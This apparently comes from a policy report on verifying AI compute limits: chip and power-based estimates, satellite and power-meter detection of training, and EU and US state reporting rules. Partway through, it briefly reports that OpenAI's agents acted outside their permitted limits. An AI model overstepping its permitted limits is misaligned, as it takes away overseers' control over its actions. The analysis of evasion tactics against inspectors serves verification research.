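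Most proposals, including the analysis by Koopmanschap and Barten, also leave out processors for home computers. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, does 16-bit arithmetic at about a sixth of the H100's speed. On paper, some 1,900 of them could replace the 320 H100s that reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 90 days, but they would do worse in practice because they have less memory and slower connections to one another. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that new training methods need less communication between chips, which would make such a cluster more practical. Registering every gaming card in the world would be a much bigger task than registering AI chips.

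The unit used to count computing capacity is approximate. Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, or in 16-bit arithmetic if a chip doesn't support the shorter format. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Actual performance also depends on memory and the connections between chips, and the best measure depends on the job. Using an index that includes memory and communication, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Measured by arithmetic alone, capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A registry should therefore record each chip's serial number and type and leave the conversion until later, so that inspectors can recalculate the totals when the parties agree on a better unit.

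## Power use and other outward signs of a data centre

A chip registry covers only the chips its keepers know about, and it doesn't show what those chips are doing. Tracking power use can help with both problems. A large AI data centre needs a strong power supply, and because its chips turn nearly all that power into heat, it also needs rows of cooling machines that satellites can photograph. At a site inspectors already know about, a power meter can show how busy the chips are, and perhaps whether they are training a model.

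### From megawatts to FLOP

An analyst who knows how much power a site can draw can estimate the number of chips there in two steps:

power for computing equipment = site power ÷ overhead for cooling and losses

number of chips = power for computing equipment ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

The number of chips then gives the possible training compute, by the hardware method described earlier.

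Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses an overhead factor at full load of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for most others. An H100 chip alone draws about 700 watts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 150 MW, or 1.5 kW each, including the rest of the servers and the network.

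A site that draws 10 MW, with an overhead factor of 1.4, has 7.1 MW for its computing equipment, enough for about 4,800 H100s. Running at 40% of their peak speed for 90 days, they would perform 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with 10,000 H100-equivalents, about twice as many. Their figure is too high for a building full of H100s but about right for one with newer chips.

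Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment at Colossus 2, in Memphis, for example, can draw 946 MW and has the computing power of 1.112 million H100s, or 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent. Cooling and other overheads add about 30% at the average site in Epoch AI's catalogue. With that overhead, 10 MW of site power would support about 9,000 H100-equivalents of the kind in Colossus 2. Colossus 2 could perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 90 days, and would pass 10<sup>27</sup>, the highest limit in the draft treaties, after 26 days.

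The next table shows how much the type of chip matters. Each row assumes 10 MW for the computing equipment alone and the mix of chips that Epoch AI estimates for one site.

| Chips | Peak FLOP per second per watt | H100-equivalents on 10 MW | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 0.67 trillion | 6,700 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana | 0.79 trillion | 7,900 | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
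| Google's site in Omaha, September 2026 | 0.84 trillion | 8,400 | 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Colossus 2 | 1.2 trillion | 11,800 | 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Google's site in Omaha, forecast for late 2028 | 2.3 trillion | 22,900 | 7.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The New Carlisle data centre can draw 10% more power than Colossus 2 but has 26% less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the Omaha site's power should grow from 237 MW to 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, while its computing power grows four and a half times. An inspector who measured only electricity use would miss most of the growth in computing power. Power limits therefore need regular updates, and inspectors need to know which chips a building contains.

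These totals assume 16-bit arithmetic, like the earlier estimates. Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit arithmetic, which would roughly double these totals.

A site's capacity is also only an upper limit on the power it uses. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60% to 80% of capacity, because chips sit idle or need repairs.

### How observers find large sites

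Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in satellite pictures: cooling units with fans on top, a row of emergency diesel generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Epoch AI uses them to catalogue the largest sites. It usually starts with a company announcement, a news report or a local rumour, then searches the area. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked for freshly cleared land there and recognised the buildings from their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for one of Meta's data centres in Ohio, they found others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

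The researchers then estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow listed in a permit gave almost exactly the same figure. Such permits are public in much of the United States. A data centre with diesel generators normally needs an air pollution permit, and the application often gives the number and size of the generators.

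The method is less accurate when there is no document to check it against. Epoch AI reckons that an estimate of the equipment's power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

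On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That is much more than the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten had to work with. But most of the 96 sites in the late-November edition are in the United States, where companies publicise their projects and local governments publish permits. Epoch has concentrated on the largest sites and warns that many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power. Its success in finding these sites is weak evidence of how well it would do in a country that was hiding a data centre.

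Governments can also search with infrared cameras, which pick up the heat from a building. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day because their chips never stop running. They doubt that satellites can tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one. Epoch AI distinguishes the two mainly by using information about who owns the building and which chips the owner has bought.

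Electricity companies' records can reveal a customer whose demand is high and hardly changes between day and night. But at 10 MW, many customers fit that description. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, probably an undercount, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. An inspectorate would need the electricity company's cooperation to see the records, and a site with its own generators might not appear in them. The records are most useful when combined with satellite pictures, because inspectors could then identify and visit buildings that look like warehouses but use as much power as a paper mill.

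Informants may reveal a data centre that can't be recognised from outside. Wasil and colleagues propose rewards and legal protection for employees, contractors and neighbours who report undeclared facilities. Their model is the American financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million between them after the bank agreed to a $415 million settlement in 2016. A government hiding a data centre could stop the people who work there from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular interviews in person. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, rate informants, interviews and espionage as the methods closest to being ready, because they need no new technology, but consider their effectiveness unclear. They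 treat satellite pictures as a supplement to stronger methods.

A large training run needs people on site. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Teague and colleagues note that common faults require someone to unplug a component or clean a cable. A secret site of that size would therefore need technicians, any of whom might reveal its existence.

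### The detection floor

The best public evidence on how small a data centre outsiders can find comes from Joshua Clymer's software, which searches satellite images for them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who analysed his results in July 2026, report that it found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university's computing cluster.

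Cooling equipment may make large data centres easier to spot than small ones. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat, which usually requires cooling towers or large water-cooled machines, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. A cooling tower on such a small building looks odd, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled machines like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. With 100 H100-equivalents, the facility fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Millions of American commercial buildings have similar units.

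Four missed sites are very weak evidence of the smallest site the software can detect. If it could find half of all sites below 10 MW, it would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The largest of the four drew 3.2 MW and the sample contained nothing between that and 10 MW, so the software might start to succeed anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't give the number of sites above 10 MW in the sample or the rate of false alarms. A search of a whole country would cover millions of buildings, and if the software wrongly picked out even one in a thousand, analysts would have thousands of false alarms to check.

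Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one piece of public research. They think the research shows that sites of that size can be detected, but not that smaller sites would escape detection. More thorough searches might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have methods that researchers don't know about.

Some larger data centres may also be hard to recognise from outside. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data centres lack the obvious outdoor cooling fans that make most large sites recognisable, yet one can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon wasn't trying to hide anything with this design. Epoch AI expects it to become less practical as chips draw more power.

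Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if owners try to hide their sites, inspectors cannot rule out undiscovered facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They consider a site at the upper end of that range difficult to conceal, but say that researchers have hardly studied concealment. Teague and colleagues judged a hidden data centre less likely to be on the seabed than underground or inside an ordinary-looking industrial building.

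### Runs that fit below the floor

The next table compares the detection floor with the limits in the draft treaties. It uses Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion of 1 kW per H100-equivalent and assumes the chips reach 40% of their 16-bit peak speed. The last column applies only to sites that nobody is hiding.

| H100-equivalents | Power | FLOP in 90 days | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> | Time to 10<sup>27</sup> | Can outsiders find it? |
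|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 9½ months | 8 years | centuries | no |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 29 days | 9½ months | 79 years | rarely |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | mostly |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 7 hours | 3 days | 9½ months | yes |

A site at the floor can perform 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days, three times what a run of 10<sup>25</sup> needs. About 3,200 H100-equivalents drawing 3.2 MW could finish that run in the same time, and a site with that many would be the size of the largest one that Clymer's software missed. A treaty that banned runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could not depend on outsiders to find violators, and outsiders would be even less able to find violations of a 10<sup>24</sup> limit.

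Searching from outside works much better for a limit of 10<sup>27</sup>. Reaching it within a year would take about 80,000 H100-equivalents, which is far above the floor but still within the range where Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might be able to hide a site. If better methods force the limit down, the site needed to reach it would also be closer to the sizes that outsiders can't see.

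For low limits, inspectors would therefore have to rely mainly on their records of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if chip tracking worked perfectly, inspectors would need to search for hidden sites only once, when a country joined the agreement, because no new chips could reach such sites afterwards. That first search would still be hard, since millions of chips are already in use.

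### What a power meter can show at a declared site

A meter on a declared site's power supply shows whether the site is busy, which an inspectorate could use to check a developer's account of its work. Suppose the computing equipment at a site can draw 100 MW, and the developer declares a few jobs that should need 40 MW in total. If the meter averages 75 MW over a month, the developer has to explain the other 35 MW. Baker and colleagues propose a version of this check, in which inspectors repeat samples of the declared work on computers they trust, then see whether all the declared jobs add up to the total implied by the meters.

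The expected figure of 40 MW is the weak point. Two programs can draw the same power while one performs far more useful arithmetic, so an owner might understate a job's efficiency and use the spare power for something else. Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to work out how to predict a job's best achievable efficiency and the power it should draw.

An inspector with a fast power meter may also be able to distinguish training from inference. In most large training runs, the chips all process a batch of data, then exchange results before starting the next. They draw more power while calculating than while communicating. Each cycle takes about a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. During inference, the chips answer users' questions, which arrive at irregular times, so power use fluctuates irregularly.

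Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program to look for this rhythm. It cuts the meter's readings into 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power swings at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then searches for a swing that persists from piece to piece, even if it gradually speeds up or slows down. In five-minute readings, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of readings without a large training run. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a perfectly steady rhythm but only 23% of those whose rhythm drifted moderately.

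The program needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages over no more than half a second, so an electricity bill or a meter that records one figure every 15 minutes would be useless. A false-alarm rate of 1% is also high for continuous monitoring, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods and a site doing no training would set off about three alarms. In the most effective of the eight disguises Kimpson and colleagues tried, the operator varied the amount of work in each cycle and hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute readings. Over a full day, however, the program still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Small models trained with this disguise also needed between 93% and 267% more compute to reach the same loss.

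These figures all come from simulated power readings. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real site with many chips. The program identifies training by a rhythm in power use, so other machines with a similar cycle can set it off. A big enough battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm entirely, but the researchers did not model this.

### Measurements on single chips

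Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded its current in five-second samples. They ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their software sorted the samples into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights.

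The researchers then tried four ways to disguise training as inference. They tested the software on each disguise after showing it examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of samples for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth, in which the chip spent most of its time on real inference and occasionally updated a small set of added weights. Adding a rule that checked for a dip in power raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

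Chips already measure their own power use, so inspectors could use those readings instead of attaching sensors. In another 2026 study, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari achieved about 98% accuracy with such readings, though only 43% against the hardest disguise. But the owner controls the software that collects the readings and could replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp's sensor avoids this problem but requires physical access to the chip, and probably a permanent presence at the site.

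Because an inspector may not be able to anticipate every disguise, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, taught software to recognise only the work an owner had declared and to flag anything else as suspicious. The study used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The software flagged at least 99.9% of five-second samples containing training, including disguised training absent from the data it had learned from. In a test that simulated continuous monitoring, training interrupted ordinary inference 188 times, for between five seconds and four minutes each time. The software caught every interruption, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

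That would be excellent for one chip, but at the same rate a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. Still, inspectors would have to monitor a sample of chips or act only on simultaneous alarms from several chips, which would make sense for a large training run. Kimpson's test model was also tiny, with 168 million weights.

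The method depends on honest recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the software flagged the idle chip as suspicious almost every time, and inspectors would soon have noticed the mistake. Corrupted recordings were more dangerous. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the software missed every sample of one kind of hidden training, with no increase in false alarms. Inspectors would need to supervise the recording process closely.

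Both experiments on real chips used conventional fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning may be harder to recognise, because the model spends much of its time producing attempted answers, which is the same work as inference. As developers use more of it, distinguishing training from inference will become less useful to an inspector. For now, power readings from a declared site are good evidence of how busy it is and promising evidence of what it is doing, but they are not yet enough on their own to support an accusation.

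### Training across many sites

All these methods become weaker if a developer splits a training run across several sites. Companies already connect large sites. Microsoft, for example, designed its Fairwater data centres to train models together across hundreds of miles, according to Data Center Frontier. Such a network is easy to see, since the Atlanta site alone can draw 636 MW. The main problem is that an inspector can't treat one site's capacity as the upper limit for a run.

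Training spread across many small sites would be a bigger problem. In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every cycle, which requires faster connections than the internet provides. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many cycles before the sites combine their changes. The connections can then be much slower, but the copies become different, and combining them can lose some of the benefit of training. In the simplest version, each site also needs enough memory for the whole model and for working data several times larger, so very small sites can't train very large models.

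The American company Prime Intellect tested this approach in 2024. It trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. At six operations per weight per token, this took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a seventeenth of the strictest limit in the draft treaties. The company reported that its chips were computing between 83% and 96% of the time, so they lost little time waiting for the network. Other groups have since attempted larger models. INTELLECT-1's results may not hold for a model 50 times bigger.

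Even if spreading a training run across many sites halved the chips' output, a developer could still hide a run that broke a low limit from satellites. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days would need about 6,400 H100-equivalents, or 64 sites with 100 each, and a satellite could not distinguish any of them from an ordinary building. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in the same time would need 6,400 such sites, and renting, supplying and maintaining them would involve so many people that the secret would be hard to keep.

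Wasil and colleagues list this kind of dispersal among the main weaknesses of searching from outside. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, so each of the 64 sites would break the rules before training began. But to find one, inspectors would need a gap in the chip records or a tip from someone who worked there.

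## Reports that developers must file on their training runs

Most large training runs take place in data centres that are not hidden, so an inspectorate can ask the developer about those runs directly. A training-run report is the AI counterpart of the declaration a state makes to the IAEA. A full report would give the run's compute, dates and location, along with the developer's safety measures and test results.

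An inspector can compare the reported compute with a legal limit. If the report gives the dates and place of the training run, the inspector can also check whether the chips at that site could have supplied that much compute in that time. Safety measures and test results are more directly related to risk than compute is.

No law now in force requires all of this. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report a compute figure but doesn't expressly require them to say where the training took place. Under American state laws, compute mainly determines which developers have to report, and the reports are about safety.

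### The American order of 2023

An earlier American rule required more. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the federal government about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They had to describe the training, the measures protecting the weights from theft, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

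The order also required anyone who acquired a computing cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, to report its location and total computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting reports every quarter on activities planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department adopted a final rule.

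### The European notification

The AI Act's rules for models apply to general-purpose ones, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) issued in July, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. A chess program or a weather model does not count, even if it was trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A model that only designs proteins would presumably not count either, although the American order had singled out biological models.

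The Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP match the most advanced ones, so it puts them in a stricter class of models "with systemic risk". Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Giving the weights away doesn't exempt a developer from these duties.

The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to know early because they have to reserve chips for a large run in advance. They should estimate the compute before training starts and notify the Commission if the estimate is over the threshold. If the estimate is under, they must track their compute during training and after release, because later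 improvements by the same company count as part of the same model.

In the notification, the developer gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and explains how it arrived at the figure. The Commission can also demand separate technical documentation, which covers training time and energy use. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can reject the argument, and it can also place an unreported model in the systemic-risk class. It must publish a list of the models in this class, which lets competitors and researchers notice if one is missing.

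### The Commission's powers and their first use

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce risks or recall the model, and impose fines.

The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises developers, may evaluate a model when a developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it has complied, or when the office is investigating a systemic risk, according to the text of the Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. The European Commission's *Article 92* states that the Commission can appoint independent experts for these evaluations and request access to the model, including its source code.

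The office sent its first requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of questions covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and covered those summaries and copyright.

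Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that in October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies and had also sent requests to Chinese companies. Arab48 says the replies concerned safety and security, which doesn't match Mondaq's more detailed account. Arab48 also says that a request does not in itself establish a breach.

On 11 September, after incidents in which OpenAI's agents had acted outside their permitted limits, a Commission spokesman warned that it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' reports, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

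### The American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, update it every year, and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk (ZwillGen, 2025). These assessments cover the risks of using models inside the company, so the law can apply to a model before its release.

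When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report with its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The report doesn't have to state how much compute the training used, or when and where it took place. A regulator in California therefore learns that the model was trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but not how many more.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its original version covered only models that had also cost more than $100 million in computing, but lawmakers replaced that test with California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* reports that they also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to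 $3 million for later ones.

New York's main addition is a register of developers. A large developer must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. An inspector could learn from the statement which company to question and who owns it, but not what the company was training.

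Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is the first state law to make developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts them with the other laws, which rely on documents that developers write themselves. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

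| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | General-purpose model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same model definition as California | Modelled on California's law |
| **Content** | Compute estimate and method; technical documentation on request | Safety framework, risk assessments, incidents | As in California, plus the company's identity and owners | Safety framework, risk assessments, incidents |
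| **Deadline** | Two weeks after reaching the threshold or learning that the model will | Model report at release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Company statement before development; incidents within 72 hours | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| **Who checks** | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and attorney general; independent auditors from 2028 |
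| **Maximum penalty** | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not filing | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Counting one model

The European guidelines and the Californian law count somewhat different things, which can decide whether a company has to report. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 500 billion weights on 24 trillion tokens. It then uses an older model with 400 billion weights to generate 20 trillion tokens of worked examples, keeps the best tenth, and trains the new model on it.

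The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the new model writes 4 trillion tokens of attempted solutions and learns from them. A separate "reward model" grades the attempts. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, compared with six for training on one, because there is no error to trace back.

| Step | FLOP | European guidelines | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | counts | counts |
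| Older model writes the synthetic data | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | counts, including the discarded nine-tenths | not mentioned |
| Training on the synthetic data | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | counts | counts |
| New model writes its attempts | 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | counts | counts |
| Learning from the attempts | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | counts | counts |
| Training the reward model | 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | does not count | not mentioned |
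| **Total** | | **1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>** | **9.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>** |

The European total passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP about a seventh of the way through pre-training. The company could have predicted this from its plans, so it should have notified the Commission before training began.

The answer is less clear in California. SB 53 counts the computing used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, but it does not mention computing used to write training data. Without that computing, the model stays 6% below the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. If a court decided to include it, the model would cross the threshold a little over a third of the way through reinforcement learning. New York uses the same definition, so the same doubt would arise there.

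The European rule on synthetic data exempts data that anyone can obtain, since a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. The guidelines also leave out safety tests, failed experiments and research that only helps the company's staff learn how to train better. A site's chips will therefore usually have done more work than its owner reports, and an inspector cannot treat the excess as evidence of cheating.

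The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. An inspector who estimates operations from chip-hours must therefore know which format the developer used, or the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two.

Suppose a second company obtains the weights and trains the model further. Under the guidelines, it takes on a developer's duties for the new version only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. In this case, the threshold is 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or 90 days on about 12,000 H100s.

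If the second company cannot know how much compute went into the original model, the limit becomes a third of 10<sup>25</sup>, or 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. That limit could be 11 times lower than the one for a company that does know. In either case, no one files a notification for the many small modifications that people make to free models.

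The rules also miss distillation. Suppose a third company buys 2 trillion tokens of the large model's answers, adds 13 trillion tokens of other text, and trains a new model with 30 billion weights on all of it. The training takes 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Generating the answers took another 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The company should include that too, but it may have to guess the amount because it doesn't know how many weights the large model has.

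The total of 4.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> is less than half the European threshold. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the large model, which was 23 times as much. This exclusion is reasonable because it lets companies follow the rule without knowing one another's secrets.

### What the reports leave out

All these figures come from the developer. The Commission accepts any estimation method, as long as the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A model honestly reported at 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could therefore be slightly over the threshold. An error of that size matters little except near a limit, but leaving out a whole stage of training, by mistake or on purpose, can matter more.

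Reports can also come too late to stop anything. The AI Act allows two weeks for a notification, and in that time a cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform nearly five times the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Commission asks for estimates before training, which reduces this problem when developers give honest ones. California's report on a new model isn't due until release, when training is over and a copy of the weights may already have been stolen.

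The reports don't cover models below the thresholds, so a regulator has to learn of them some other way. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, would not trigger a European notification, let alone meet California's definition. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that some models below the state of the art might also pose systemic risks, for example because many people use them or because additional software extends what they can do. The Commission can designate such a model, but it has to find the model first.

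The AI Act also covers only models placed on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those still in research or development, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. A company has to notify early about a model it expects to sell in Europe, but it might never have to report its best model if it keeps that model for its own use.

Secret and military programmes are largely outside these laws. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and an American state cannot make the federal government report on its own projects. A foreign developer with no business in Europe or the United States has no reason to file.

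### Penalties, records and whistleblowers

Supporters of reporting can answer that lying to a regulator is risky for a company. European fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could have to pay €300 million. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that an order to stop using a system until its provider can prove compliance might hurt more. He expects such orders to outnumber major fines in the first year.

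The American fines are weaker. A fine of $1 million would add less than 1% to the roughly $125 million cost of a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. California's ban on false statements also covers only catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them, not the amount of compute. A company that undercounted its compute to stay below the threshold would break the law by failing to file, and a missing report is harder for the state to notice than a false statement in a published document.

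But a false figure is hard to keep consistent with a company's other records. The Commission expects developers to document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty of their estimates. A company that left out part of a run would have to make these documents match its cloud bills, chip purchases and engineers' messages. An official who doubted the figure could ask how the company calculated it, and the company could also be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. From 2028, auditors in Illinois may also find discrepancies, though only at companies that the law covers.

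Many people inside a company can know that a developer's report is false. The AI Office has set up a secure inbox for employees, contractors and others who work with developers. According to Help Net Security, informants can write in any official EU language, follow the progress of their tip and answer further questions anonymously. An engineer could therefore tell the office which logs to ask for without being identified.

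The office has a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model, but these companies are less likely to know how much compute went into that model. Complaints from the public go through a third tool, which isn't anonymous and doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers.

California protects employees who tell a regulator about a serious danger to the public or a violation of its frontier AI law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). This protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the cluster and knows how long the chips ran would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Illinois also protects whistleblowers and requires confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois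 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

These protections make reports more credible where employees can safely speak and the company could lose a market. They are much less useful against a government that trains a model in secret, which can exempt the project from fines and imprison anyone who talks about it.

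## Checking a reported run against the computers' own records

An inspector would rather not depend on a developer's honesty or on an employee willing to expose a lie, and training allows another kind of check. The weights after each training step follow from the weights before it, the data and the code, so anyone with all three can repeat the step and see whether it produces the reported result.

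*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023; Chinchilla was a language model from the company DeepMind) presents a verification scheme based on this fact. The scheme builds on "proof-of-learning", a 2021 method for showing that someone did the computing used to train a model.

### From a chip's log to a repeated calculation

The scheme works as follows:

1. While an AI chip is running, its built-in software occasionally takes a digital fingerprint of the weights in its memory and stores it for an inspector to collect later.
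2. The developer keeps a record of the run: the code, the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals, called checkpoints.
3. The inspector picks chips at random and reads their fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer must produce the record of the run it came from. The inspector calculates the fingerprint of the saved weights and checks that the two match.
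5. The inspector picks segments of the run at random, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the training on the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

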